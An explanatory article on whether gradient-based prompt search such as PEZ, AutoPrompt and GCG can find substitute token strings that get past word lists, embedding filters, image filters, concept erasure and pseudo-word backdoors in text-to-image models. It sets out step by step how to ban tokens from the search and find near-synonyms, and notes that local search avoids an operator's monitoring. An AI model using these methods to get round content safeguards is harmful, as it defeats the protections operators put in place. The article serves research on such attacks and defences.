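# Can gradient-based prompt search recover blocked concepts in text-to-image models?

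## What does it mean to block a concept, and to recover it?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Some, such as Midjourney, run as hosted services on a company's computers. Others, such as Stable Diffusion, are files that anyone can download and run at home. Whoever operates or publishes a model usually wants to stop it from producing certain pictures, such as gore, copies of a protected photograph, or a famous building in flames that could pass for news. They block these concepts by banning words, running classifiers over prompts and images, retraining the model until it no longer draws the concept, or planting a trap in an add-on file.

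Researchers have written programs that search for prompts automatically. The best-known one that uses gradients is PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023). It outputs a string of words and word fragments, often half gibberish, that a model treats much like a target picture or text. If an operator bans the word "fire", such a program might find another string that has the same effect. Whether it can depends on what the block checks. To see why, we can follow the prompt "a photo of a tower on fire" through the model.

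### From prompt to picture

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses, has 49,152 entries. All seven words of the tower prompt are common enough to be single tokens, but a rare or misspelled word is split into pieces. Each token has a number that identifies its row in a table, where the model stores a vector called the token embedding. At this stage, the vector for "fire" is the same regardless of the surrounding words. Every later step works on vectors rather than letters.

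The text encoder then mixes these vectors so that each position takes in some of its context. Its output is the text embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, according to *SafeGuider* (2025), this is a matrix of 77 rows and 768 columns, with one row for each position, however short the prompt is. In CLIP's encoder, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the row for "fire" can contain something about the tower, but the row for "tower" contains nothing about fire. CLIP uses the row at the end-of-prompt marker, which comes after all the words, as its summary of the whole text. "Text embedding" can therefore mean the full matrix or the single summary vector. The part of the model that generates the image uses the full matrix, whereas PEZ and some filters score only the summary. Two prompts could therefore have very similar summaries and still differ in the rows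 that shape the image.

The drawing is the work of a diffusion model, in the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder, a pair of networks, learns to squeeze images into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and to expand the grid back into an image. At a reduction factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels square becomes a grid 64 cells square. In training, a second network receives a latent $z_t$ to which the researchers have added noise $\epsilon$, together with the time step $t$ and the text embedding $\tau(y)$ of the caption $y$, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

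$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2.$$

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished latent into an image in a single pass.

The prompt enters this process through layers of cross-attention, which compute

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Each patch of the half-finished picture supplies a query, a row of $Q$. Each row of the text embedding supplies a key (in $K$) and a value (in $V$), and $d$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^T$ scores every patch against every row of the text. The softmax turns each patch's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the patch receives the weighted sum of the values. Stable Diffusion does this on grids 64, 32, 16 and 8 cells wide, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). The weights for each word can be drawn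 as a map, and *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows such maps for "bear" and "bird" in a picture by Imagen, another text-to-image model. In the tower picture, "tower" would probably have its largest weights on the masonry and "fire" on the flames, but the rows also carry context, so the division is unlikely to be clean.

Newer systems have a more complicated path from prompt to image. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) gave a later Stable Diffusion model a second text encoder, so a string that imitates "fire" in one encoder must also pass through the other. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and web search before the final image, so the user's string may be only the starting point. The simple path fits the open models in which researchers can inspect every step.

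### CLIP, and prompts nobody can type

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images with captions that they collected from the internet. A batch of $N$ pairs gives $N^2$ combinations of image and text, of which $N$ are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers it for the other $N^2-N$. Their batch size was 32,768, so each batch gave about a billion combinations.

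Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and equals 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Since "a tower on fire" and "a burning tower" suit the same photographs, training pushes their vectors towards the same region, although the two share few letters. It gives no guarantee that only sensible English ends up there. CLIP learned from captions that people had written, and most of the possible strings of tokens never occur in captions at all. Prompt search lives off that gap.

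A hard prompt is a string of real tokens, so it can be typed into any interface. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that an optimiser has adjusted freely and that need not match any row of the token table. Soft prompts are easier to optimise because vectors, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts. But users of a hosted service cannot submit a soft prompt through a text box, which accepts only text. Soft prompts also transfer poorly between models. Wen and colleagues optimised prompts on CLIP to describe images from LAION, a large web collection, then fed them to a version of Stable Diffusion with the same text encoder. Images generated from soft prompts of eight vectors had a similarity of 0.408 to the originals, compared with 0.697 for PEZ's hard prompts of eight tokens.

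One kind of soft prompt is nevertheless widely used. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) presents Textual Inversion, a method for getting a model to draw a particular object it hasn't seen in training, such as someone's own teapot. The method takes three to five images of the object and adds a placeholder, written S\*, to the token table. It starts S\* at the embedding of a rough description, such as "sculpture", freezes the rest of the model, and adjusts that one vector, typically over 5,000 steps, until prompts like "A photo of S\*" reproduce the images. The resulting pseudo-word can be used in sentences like any other noun. If S\* was learned from images of a particular tower, "a photo of S\* on fire" is a prompt for that tower in flames.

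People share and sell pseudo-words on sites such as Civitai. A pseudo-word file for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is only around 30 KB, according to *THEMIS*, a study by Wu, Zhang and colleagues on how to stop pseudo-word misuse. The file works only with the matching model, because version 1.5 stores 768 numbers per token and version 2.1 stores 1,024.

### Where the blocks sit

A **word list** is checked against the typed prompt before anything else happens, and the prompt is rejected if it contains a listed word or substring. Only someone who controls the text box can enforce one. In early 2023 Midjourney banned "placenta" and several other anatomical words but allowed "liver" and "kidney", as MIT Technology Review reported in *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words* (2023). Its founder, David Holz, called the bans a stopgap, and moderators adjusted them periodically. A list that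 contains "fire" blocks the tower prompt. If it matches substrings, it also blocks "a cat by the fireplace", and it lets "a tower in flames" through until somebody adds "flames".

An **embedding filter** checks the vectors that the text encoder produces rather than the spelling of the prompt. *SafeGuider* scores the summary vector of the prompt. *CGCE* (2025) feeds a classifier the embeddings of the prompt and of the forbidden concept, and intervenes when the output passes a threshold. Instead of refusing the prompt, it alters the embedding until the classifier no longer detects the concept, then lets the model generate the image. A user who asks for a burning tower gets a tower without flames, and perhaps no notice of the change. To use such a filter, an operator must run the encoder and control what passes from it to the diffusion model.

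An **image filter** checks the finished picture. It works regardless of how the prompt is worded, but the model has to generate a full image before each check. An operator can combine it with earlier checks. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, which concerns a video model, lists classifiers for the prompt and the output frames, in addition to safeguards from the company's image products.

All three need an operator between the user and the model. Someone who runs a downloaded model can delete them, which is one reason for **concept erasure**, a change to the weights themselves. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, distinguish fine-tuning from closed-form edits, which calculate the new weights directly. They also include interventions during generation that leave the weights unchanged. Methods also differ in which part of the model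 they act on. *TEA* (2026) retrains only the text encoder, so that prompts with the concept are encoded like prompts for a chosen substitute. For example, "a tower on fire" would be encoded like "a tower". *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) surveys methods that act deeper, in the cross-attention layers or the rest of the denoising network. *TEA* dismisses word lists and image classifiers as easy to bypass, but that judgment may be biased because the paper proposes an alternative. Erasure also has a weakness, since it affects only the altered copy and anyone with the earlier weights still has the concept.

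Wu and colleagues start from that worst case. A defender publishes a pseudo-word for, say, the Eiffel Tower, and the user runs it at home on an unaltered model without filters. The defender controls only the pseudo-word's vector, so they train a **backdoor** into it, a response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. With ordinary prompts the pseudo-word produces the Eiffel Tower, but with "on fire" it produces a red teapot. This response results from how the encoder and the diffusion model combine the vectors, not from a separate component that inspects the prompt, so anyone who downloads the file also gets the backdoor. It protects only that one pseudo-word, and the same model will still draw any other tower on fire.

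### Three tests of recovery

It is easy to call a block broken because a prompt got past it, or because something orange appeared in the picture. Recovery here means that one prompt passes three tests:

1. The block does not act. The word list accepts the prompt, the embedding filter leaves the embedding alone, the image filter releases the picture, the teapot stays away.
2. The concept appears in the image. There are flames.
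3. The rest of the request survives. The flames are on a tower, and if the user asked for the Eiffel Tower, on the Eiffel Tower.

Suppose the operator bans "fire". A random string of permitted tokens passes the first test but fails the second, because the picture has no fire in it. The prompt "flames" passes the first two but fails the third, because the tower is missing. Under an image filter, the model may draw a burning tower that the user never sees, and that picture would pass the second and third tests but fail the first. Wu and colleagues saw the tower disappear when they attacked their own backdoor. Some substitutes for the blocked words produced flames, but the Eiffel Tower was no longer in the picture. They counted this as a failed attack, because they require a successful one to preserve the pseudo-word's normal use as well as show the forbidden content.

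Erasure does not quite fit this scheme. An altered model has no separate blocking step, so the only sign that a prompt has got around the erasure is that the concept appears, and the first test merges into the second. Passing the first test also does not mean the prompt is allowed. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* state that an input the system does not block may still be against the rules.

People can judge the second and third tests by eye. Many experiments instead use CLIP scores, which are easy to misread because their scale depends on what is being compared. For an ordinary Eiffel Tower pseudo-word in Stable Diffusion 2, Wu and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.81 between the generated pictures and real ones, but only 0.29 between the generated pictures and their prompts. A text score of 0.29 therefore does not indicate a poor match. A single score also cannot settle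 both tests, because a picture of a bonfire may match "on fire" very well without showing a tower.

The question is therefore whether a gradient-based search over token strings finds any that pass all three tests. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input would most improve a score. Without some such guide, the search would be hopeless, because CLIP's vocabulary allows more than $10^{37}$ strings of eight tokens. If the search fails, a working string may still exist. If "a tower in flames" already passes, success is little evidence that the search is useful, because any user could have found a working string with a thesaurus.

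The answer is uncertain because the search and the block may measure the same thing. PEZ looks for tokens that the encoder places close to "fire". A word list does not measure this closeness, but an embedding filter does, and a backdoor triggered by the vector for "fire" may well be triggered by nearby vectors too. A string close enough to "fire" to produce flames in the image may therefore also be close enough to trigger the block.

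## How does PEZ search for a string of tokens?

Gradient descent improves a score by repeatedly making small changes to the numbers in an input. This doesn't work on tokens, because a token's number only identifies its row in the embedding table. The row after "flame" may belong to an unrelated word, and no token lies halfway between "candle" and "flame". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* that looking up a row has no derivative. The gradient therefore cannot pass back through the table to the token numbers.

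The gradient does reach the vectors that come out of the table. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, a prompt of eight tokens becomes 8,192 numbers that an optimiser can adjust. But the first adjustment turns the prompt into a soft prompt, whose vectors no longer match actual tokens. After optimisation, the soft prompt can be projected back to tokens by replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding, but Wen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Khashabi and colleagues in which this badly damaged prompts that had worked well. The encoder was trained only on rows of the table, so a point between rows can have an effect that none of the nearby tokens has.

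### The algorithm

PEZ keeps a soft prompt and a hard prompt side by side. The soft prompt $P = [e_1, \dots, e_M]$ holds $M$ vectors. $\text{Proj}_E$ stands for projection onto the token table $E$, and $L$ is a loss, a number that is smaller when the prompt is better. The search runs as follows:

1. Pick $M$ rows of the token table at random and copy them into $P$.
2. Project the soft prompt onto real tokens: $P' = \text{Proj}_E(P)$.
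3. Run the encoder on the real tokens and calculate the gradient there: $g = \nabla_{P'} L(P')$.
4. Apply that gradient to the soft prompt: $P \leftarrow P - \gamma g$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Project once more and return the tokens.

PEZ calculates the gradient at the projected prompt, which is made of real tokens, and uses it to update the soft prompt $P$. The true gradient of the projected loss with respect to $P$ is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to $P$ leaves the nearest tokens, and therefore the loss, unchanged. PEZ avoids this by ignoring the projection when it calculates the gradient. This is an approximation, and it isn't guaranteed to point the right way when the soft prompt is far from the real tokens. The advantage is that every gradient comes from a prompt that somebody could type, and the soft prompt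 accumulates updates that are too small to change a token on their own.

PEZ updates all $M$ tokens at once. The gradient for each token estimates the effect of changing that token alone, but several others may change in the same step.

Wen and colleagues ran PEZ on a single workstation graphics card, with eight tokens, 3,000 steps and a step size of 0.1. They applied the gradient with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each step and slightly shrinks the numbers being optimized towards zero. Because the random start affects where the search ends, they also tried running the search from five starts and keeping the result with the lowest loss.

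### Two targets

The loss decides what the search is looking for. In their main experiments Wen and colleagues started from a picture $x$ and looked for a prompt to match it:

$$L(P, x) = 1 - \cos(f(P), g(x)).$$

Here $f$ is CLIP's text encoder, $g$ is its image encoder (a different $g$ from the gradient above), and $f(P)$ is the summary vector of the prompt. The loss is 0 when the text and image vectors point in the same direction. The search does not use the diffusion model.

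Their second loss replaces the picture with another prompt:

$$L(P) = 1 - \cos(f(P_{\text{target}}), f(P)).$$

PEZ can work from a phrase, without a photograph. It encodes the phrase once with CLIP and searches for tokens whose summary vector points the same way. "Hard Prompts Made Easy" introduced this search for prompt distillation, which means shortening a long prompt while keeping its effect. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, and hand-written prompts are often padded with phrases such as "highly detailed". The same loss can also be used to look for a substitute for a known phrase, such as another way to say "a tower on fire".

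The loss has no term for the block, so the best answer to an unrestricted search is the blocked phrase itself, which has a loss of exactly 0 but is useless. To get a substitute, the searcher has to remove the banned tokens from the table before projecting, so that no vector can land on them. This is easy in PEZ. Wen and colleagues allowed projection only onto a bank of keywords in one experiment, and removing a few rows is the same operation with a longer list of allowed tokens. Removing the row for "fire" would not be enough against a filter that matches substrings, because "fireplace" contains the same letters and two fragments can spell the word when joined.

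The searcher must also choose how much of the request to put in the target. If the target is "a tower on fire", the tokens have to represent both the tower and the fire. Targeting only "fire" is easier, and the searcher can then put "a photo of a tower" before the resulting string. But CLIP's encoder processes each token using the ones before it, so a string that resembles "fire" on its own may resemble it less when it follows those words.

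### From teapot to fire

The whole procedure can be followed by hand in a toy case with one token and two dimensions. Suppose the token table has only four rows:

- teapot (0, 1)
- candle (0.6, 0.8)
- flame (0.90, 0.436)
- fire (1, 0)

Suppose also that the encoder passes a token's vector through unchanged. The target direction is (1, 0), the step size is 0.3, and the search starts at teapot. All four vectors have length 1. The cosine between a unit vector $p$ and a target $t$ rises fastest in the direction $t - (p \cdot t)\,p$. This direction is (1, 0) at teapot, (0.64, −0.48) at candle, and (0.19, −0.392) at flame. PEZ adds 0.3 times this direction to the soft prompt at every update.

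| Update | Gradient taken at | Soft prompt afterwards | Nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | teapot | (0.30, 1.00) | teapot |
| 2 | teapot | (0.60, 1.00) | candle |
| 3 | candle | (0.79, 0.86) | candle |
| 4 | candle | (0.98, 0.71) | flame |
| 5 | flame | (1.04, 0.59) | flame |
| 6 | flame | (1.10, 0.48) | flame |
| 7 | flame | (1.16, 0.36) | flame |
| 8 | flame | (1.21, 0.24) | fire |

The first update moves the soft prompt towards "candle", but not far enough to change the token. The second changes the token to "candle". The search takes four updates to leave "flame" because the gradient shrinks as the cosine approaches 1. At "fire", the gradient is zero and the search stops.

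If we ban "fire" by deleting its row, the first seven updates stay the same, but after the eighth the nearest remaining token is still flame. The gradient at flame keeps pushing the soft prompt in the same direction, and by the eleventh update the soft prompt has gone past the target direction. The projection remains flame however long the search runs, and the result has a cosine of 0.90 with the banned word. This is a small example of the dilemma from the end of the last section. A word list that contains only "fire" lets "flame" through. A filter that rejected any vector with a cosine above 0.85 would catch it, leaving candle, at 0.6, as the best token.

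Compare a method that projects after every step and throws the remainder away:

$$P \leftarrow \text{Proj}_E(P - \gamma g).$$

With projection after every update, the first update also reaches (0.30, 1.00), but the search then snaps back to teapot at (0, 1) and repeats the same step indefinitely. It needs a step size above one third to reach candle at all. At 0.4 it gets stuck at flame even though fire is in the table, which could mislead a researcher into thinking that the vocabulary holds nothing better. At 0.6 it reaches fire in three updates, faster than PEZ did at 0.3. So projecting every time can work, but only with a well-chosen step size, whereas PEZ reaches fire even with a step size of 0.01, after a little over 200 updates.

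Wen and colleagues saw much the same in real prompts. They compared PEZ with two methods that project after every step, AutoPrompt-SGD and FluentPrompt, at step sizes from 0.001 to 100. FluentPrompt also adds random noise to each step. PEZ gave good results across the range. The other two were sensitive to step size, and at small step sizes their prompts were hardly better than random ones. With suitable settings the gap was small. AutoPrompt-SGD scored only 0.008 below PEZ on LAION images, which suggests that the main benefit of the soft prompt is that PEZ needs little tuning.

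The encoder in the toy case does nothing, so optimising a soft prompt freely and projecting once at the end would also find "fire". There is a reason to take the gradient at real tokens only when the encoder is a real one, because it can respond differently to points between tokens than to the tokens themselves.

### An idea from low-precision networks

PEZ takes its central idea from *BinaryConnect* (Courbariaux, Bengio and David, 2015), which trains neural networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1 so that hardware can replace most multiplications with additions. Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, and a weight of +1 that changes slightly rounds back to +1. *BinaryConnect* therefore stores a real-valued copy of every weight. The network uses the rounded weights to calculate its output and gradients, and the optimiser uses the gradients to update the stored copy. On CIFAR-10,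 a standard set of small photographs, a network trained this way misclassified 9.90% of test images, compared with 10.64% for the same network with ordinary weights.

Li, De and colleagues (2017), in *Training Quantized Nets*, write the update as

$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \alpha_t \nabla f(Q(w^t)),$$

where $Q$ is the rounding function and $\alpha_t$ the step size. With the soft prompt in place of $w$ and projection in place of $Q$, this is PEZ. The grid is very different, however. A binary weight has two possible values, while a vector in PEZ has to find the nearest of some 49,000 points scattered irregularly through a space of about a thousand dimensions.

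Li and colleagues also describe the teapot problem. They warn that if a method rounds after every update and the updates are much smaller than the grid spacing, the weights may never move from their starting values. *Direct Quantized Training of Language Models with Stochastic Rounding* (2024) reports that a small language model whose weights could take only three values failed to converge with plain rounding after each update.

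Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with odds that depend on the distance. A value of 0.3 becomes 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, so small updates count on average. Wen and colleagues use this name for any method that projects between steps, but AutoPrompt-SGD always projects to the nearest token, which makes it plain rounding. They also write that stochastic rounding lacks the convergence guarantees of continuous optimisation, which is partly true. For convex problems (those shaped like a single bowl), Li and colleagues prove that it gets within a fixed distance of the best value. On bumpier problems, a smaller step size makes moves rarer but no likelier to go in the right direction, so it doesn't help the search settle on a good solution. A smaller step size does help when the method stores a real-valued copy.

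These proofs don't apply to prompts, because a text encoder is far from convex, but one of their caveats does. The BinaryConnect results are about the stored copy of the weights, and the rounded weights may keep flipping when that copy is near a boundary. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) saw similar behaviour in PEZ when they compared several search methods in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*. The quality of PEZ's prompts varied widely from step to step, with sharp peaks well above the average. They therefore kept the best prompt from the whole run, whereas the algorithm published by Wen and colleagues returns the last one.

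### Ranking swaps and testing them

The gradient can also serve as a way to draw up a shortlist. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) did this in *AutoPrompt*, the method from which AutoPrompt-SGD takes its name but not its procedure. They were studying what language models know, and searched for a few extra tokens that would make a model fill in a blank correctly. For one position in the prompt, AutoPrompt scores each token $w$ in the vocabulary by

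$$w^{\top} \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}),$$

the dot product of the token's embedding with the gradient of the log-probability of the right answer $y$. This estimates how much a swap to that token would help. AutoPrompt then puts each of the top $k$ candidates into the prompt, runs the model, and keeps the best.

In the toy case, the gradient at teapot gives scores of 0 for teapot, 0.6 for candle, 0.90 for flame and 1 for fire. AutoPrompt would go to fire in one move, or to flame if fire were banned. The example is unusually easy for AutoPrompt because the toy score is exactly linear for vectors of length 1. In a real encoder, the gradient is accurate only close to the current token, and a swap moves far from it, so the testing matters.

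Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for language models, works on the same principle. It ranks swaps at every position in the prompt, tests a random batch of the best ones, and makes the single swap that lowers the loss most. Williams and colleagues adapted it to CLIP with batches of 512, which comes to about 1.5 million test runs of the encoder over 3,000 steps, compared with 3,000 forward and backward passes for PEZ. GCG came close to its best result within about 25 steps and then barely improved. PEZ improved more slowly per step but kept improving, and it needed much less computing time overall.

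Williams and colleagues also ran a search without gradients, which tested 512 random swaps at a time and kept the best. It performed almost the same as GCG despite the size of the vocabulary, and the researchers could not explain why the gradient made so little difference. Apparently, the score alone can be enough to guide a search. If so, an operator who hides an encoder's gradients but lets people score prompts with it gains little protection.

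### What the searcher needs

PEZ, AutoPrompt and GCG all need gradients, so the searcher must have a copy of the encoder's weights. Anyone can download the weights of Stable Diffusion's encoders. If a hosted service keeps its encoder secret, the searcher has to use a public encoder and hope that the string also works on the service, as Wen and colleagues did with Midjourney. The searcher doesn't need gradients of the diffusion model, which would take far more memory. According to Wang and colleagues, tracing a gradient back through 50 denoising steps of the first Stable Diffusion takes around 750 GB. They reduce this by tracing only one step and estimating the finished image from there. To get around the lookup problem, they feed the model a weighted mixture of candidate words, adjust the mixture's weights, and then sample actual words from the result.

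Other methods need only forward passes, which means that they run the encoder and read its output. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) present one in *Visually Guided Decoding*. A language model proposes likely next words, and CLIP scores how well each continuation matches a target picture. The search keeps the ten best partial prompts, extends each with the ten likeliest continuations, and cuts the resulting hundred back to ten. Formally, it looks for the text $T$ that maximises

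$$P_{\text{CLIP}}(I \mid T)\, P_{\text{LLM}}(T)^{\alpha},$$

where $I$ is the picture and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the language model. The second factor makes the prompts readable, at some cost in similarity: with 32 tokens on LAION images, the basic version scored 0.493 and PEZ 0.530. PEZ's loss for images has no such factor, so it has no reason to prefer a sentence to a jumble of fragments. For someone looking for a substitute for a banned word this could cut either way. A language model tends to suggest the words that the author of a word list would also think of.

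In *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) use one model to describe the picture and CLIP to pick style terms from a prepared list. A language model combines the description and terms into candidate prompts, and CLIP chooses among them. The researchers use PEZ as a baseline and object that gradient methods optimise vectors that often match no valid token. This is true of PEZ's soft prompt, but PEZ scores and returns only prompts made of real tokens.

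The searches that need the least access use only images from the model, with no encoder. Wang and colleagues use an evolutionary search, which recombines and mutates the word choices of the most successful prompts, and they note that it can run on its own when the model is available only through a service. Each test requires generating a complete image, so GCG's batch size would mean at least 512 images per step. The scores are also noisy. Liu and colleagues show that images from the same prompt can differ considerably in how closely they resemble the target, depending on the random noise the model starts from.

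A search that runs against the complete system has an advantage over PEZ because its results show when a prompt is refused. PEZ measures only closeness to the target, so the searcher learns whether the block acts only after submitting the finished string. However, sending thousands of similar requests to a service leaves a record that the operator can monitor, while running PEZ on a private computer does not.

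## Are the strings it finds near-synonyms, and do they carry the concept?

Some of the strings are near-synonyms, but more often they mix a few relevant words with brand names, emoji and word fragments. A string may also score very well in CLIP yet produce mediocre pictures. This is partly because a string can be "close to fire" in its token embeddings, in its CLIP similarity, or in the pictures it produces. PEZ uses the first to choose tokens and the second to score them, and it never checks the third.

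### Three kinds of closeness

PEZ compares token embeddings when it projects and text embeddings when it calculates the loss. But the user wants an image like the one "a tower on fire" would have produced.

Tokens that are close in the token table are not necessarily close after the encoder. CLIP's training compares whole captions with whole images, so it doesn't directly reward the model for storing "fire" near "blaze". Still, distances in the table seem to carry some meaning. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Zheng and Fang (2026) compared two genetic algorithms, which are searches that recombine and mutate their best strings. DiscreteGA mutates a string by replacing a token with a random one. EmbGA blends the token embeddings of two parent strings, moves some positions part of the way towards a random token's embedding, and then projects the result onto real tokens. On photographs from COCO, a standard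 collection of captioned everyday scenes, EmbGA's strings had an average CLIP similarity of 0.445 to the pictures, against 0.413 for DiscreteGA, so small steps in the token table help, but not by much.

Closeness between text embeddings does not settle what the picture looks like either. Suppose that $t$ is the summary vector of "a tower on fire", scaled to length 1, and that a string has a cosine of 0.9 with it. The string's own unit vector is then

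$$u = 0.9\,t + 0.44\,r,$$

where $r$ is some unit vector at right angles to $t$. A second string $v$ with the same score has a different remainder $r'$, and the cosine between the two strings is

$$u \cdot v = 0.81 + 0.19\,(r \cdot r').$$

If two strings each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the target, their similarity to each other can be anything from 0.62 to 1. Two strings with identical scores may therefore be much further from each other than either is from the target. One might add a night sky and the other might leave out the tower, yet both would have the same loss. Even two prompts with the same summary vector can differ in the per-token vectors that the diffusion model uses, and a single prompt gives different pictures from different starting noise.

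### What the strings are made of

Wen and colleagues gave PEZ a picture of a campfire under a starry sky. PEZ found a string containing "milkyway" and "campfire", surrounded by gibberish. Another string contains an emoji, which the researchers think represents the trees at the sides of the picture and the picture's colours.

Williams and colleagues report what several methods found for a picture of a friendly goblin covered in branches and moss. The twenty tokens from PEZ include "goofy", "smiling", "scary", "orc" and "loki", as well as fragments such as "ytree" and "newmlb". They do not include "goblin", although a random search did find it. GCG, which ranks token swaps by gradient and then tests them, found "criticalrole", the run-together name of a web series about Dungeons & Dragons. This token evokes a wide range of fantasy creatures, though it is not a synonym for "goblin". GCG also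 returned "goog", which has no obvious connection with the picture.

This mixture follows from how the search works. The loss scores the string as a whole and has no term for readability. The number of tokens is fixed in advance, so every position must be filled. Once "campfire" and "milkyway" have supplied most of the content, the remaining positions can raise the score only slightly, and the search accepts any token that does so. Grammar doesn't improve the score, because CLIP treats text much like a bag of words and mostly ignores order. Ordinary captions use many of their tokens for grammar. Those that Williams and colleagues got from an automatic captioner averaged 10.6 tokens, but only 5.8 after they removed words like "the" and "with".

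Some, but not all, of the gibberish can be removed without losing the concept. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, searched for a few tokens that, when added to the end of a prompt, would make Stable Diffusion draw a different object from the one named. They then removed tokens to see which ones mattered. Two tokens, "chained" and "porsche", were enough to turn a red panda in a forest into a car. Turning a guitar in a music store into a piano took all five tokens of "serendipity upright three bank piano", even though "piano" alone would seem to be enough.

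Their strings also relate to the concepts in different ways. For a turtle, the search found "tortoise", which is close to a dictionary synonym, and for a cabin it found "cottages". But "Porsche" is an example of a car, and "cashier", found for a shopping mall, is a person who works in one. For "fire", we might expect "blaze", "bonfire", "firefighters" or the name of a famous fire. A thesaurus would list "blaze", while "firefighters" would probably put people in helmets in the picture.

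Unless restricted, the search tends to put the target word itself in the string. When Shahgir and colleagues banned the tokens for that word, the search found synonyms, or the same word split into different tokens. The split words may be useless in practice, because if someone types two fragments that together spell "fire" into a text box, the tokenizer will normally turn them back into the single token for "fire".

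### Matching pictures when nothing is blocked

The first large test of PEZ involved no blocked concepts. In 2023, Wen and colleagues took 100 pictures from each of four collections: LAION, COCO, Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) and Lexica.art (AI-generated paintings). For each picture, they searched for an eight-token string using the CLIP model whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 2 uses. They then generated new pictures from the string and used a larger CLIP model, not used in the search, to compare them with the original. The average similarity was 0.697 on LAION, 0.674 on COCO, 0.602 on Celeb-A and 0.711 on Lexica.art.

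Soft prompts transferred badly to Stable Diffusion but still scored 0.420 on COCO, so a failed prompt probably scores about 0.4. Measured from there rather than from 0, PEZ's 0.67 is somewhat nearer to failure than to an identical picture, which would score 1. But the realistic maximum is also well below 1, because no prompt can reproduce a picture exactly when the starting noise is different.

CLIP Interrogator is a better baseline. It writes a caption with a separate model, then adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000 until it reaches CLIP's 77-token limit. It scored higher than PEZ on LAION (0.707), COCO (0.690) and the paintings (0.762), but only 0.558 on the portraits, for which its bank has few suitable words. When Wen and colleagues cut its prompts to eight tokens, its score on LAION fell to 0.539. That comparison favors PEZ, because the tool puts its caption first and eight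 tokens may be too few to hold even the caption. More importantly, PEZ's eight-token prompts, though partly gibberish, did nearly as well as prompts almost ten times as long.

Longer strings kept lowering the loss, but the pictures improved only up to about 16 tokens. Beyond that, the search was fitting details of CLIP's image encoder that didn't usefully change what Stable Diffusion drew. Williams and colleagues, who allowed at least eight tokens, found that the exact number hardly mattered.

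A string can also fit one picture too closely to describe the concept in it. In *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, Jin, Sung and colleagues (2026) adapted PEZ to image classification, in which CLIP compares each image with one prompt per class. When the search had one example image per class, CLIP classified 42.4% of images correctly on average over eleven datasets, compared with 56.0% for the plain prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Sixteen examples per class improved the results, though unevenly. The strings beat the plain prompt on types of flower (75.5% against 61.2%) but did worse than it on dishes of food (70.5% against 75.2%). Running PEZ on one photograph of a burning tower may therefore produce a string that is partly about the weather, the camera angle and the crowd.

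A searcher who has a phrase for the target avoids that problem. Wen and colleagues ran the closest experiment, on prompt distillation. They tried lengths from 70% down to 10% of the original prompt, and even strings of three or four tokens gave pictures very similar in concept. This is encouraging, but no words were banned, so a short string could keep the most important words of the original prompt.

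### Higher scores without better pictures

Williams and colleagues tested how far the CLIP score can be trusted. They took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten pictures from each with version 2.1, and used seven methods to recover a prompt from every picture. Five of the methods (PEZ, GCG, random search, and two versions of AutoDAN) search for a string with high CLIP similarity to the picture. AutoDAN builds its string one token at a time, and one of the two versions uses a language model to keep it readable. The remaining methods are BLIP-2, which writes a caption, and PRISM, which has a vision-language model write a prompt, inspect the resulting picture, and revise the prompt over several rounds.

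All five searches produced strings with higher CLIP similarity to the picture than the prompt that generated it. If CLIP similarity reliably measured how well a prompt yields a picture, the original prompt should be very hard to beat.

One measure of the pictures themselves was the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares two sets of images by the features an image-recognition network finds in them. Lower values are better, and new pictures from the original prompts scored about 0. PRISM scored 0.0385, PEZ 0.0482 and the BLIP-2 captions 0.0489. On a related measure, the captions were slightly ahead of PEZ. PRISM's wording was closest to the original prompts, with a similarity of 0.440, followed by BLIP-2 with 0.397 and PEZ with 0.346.

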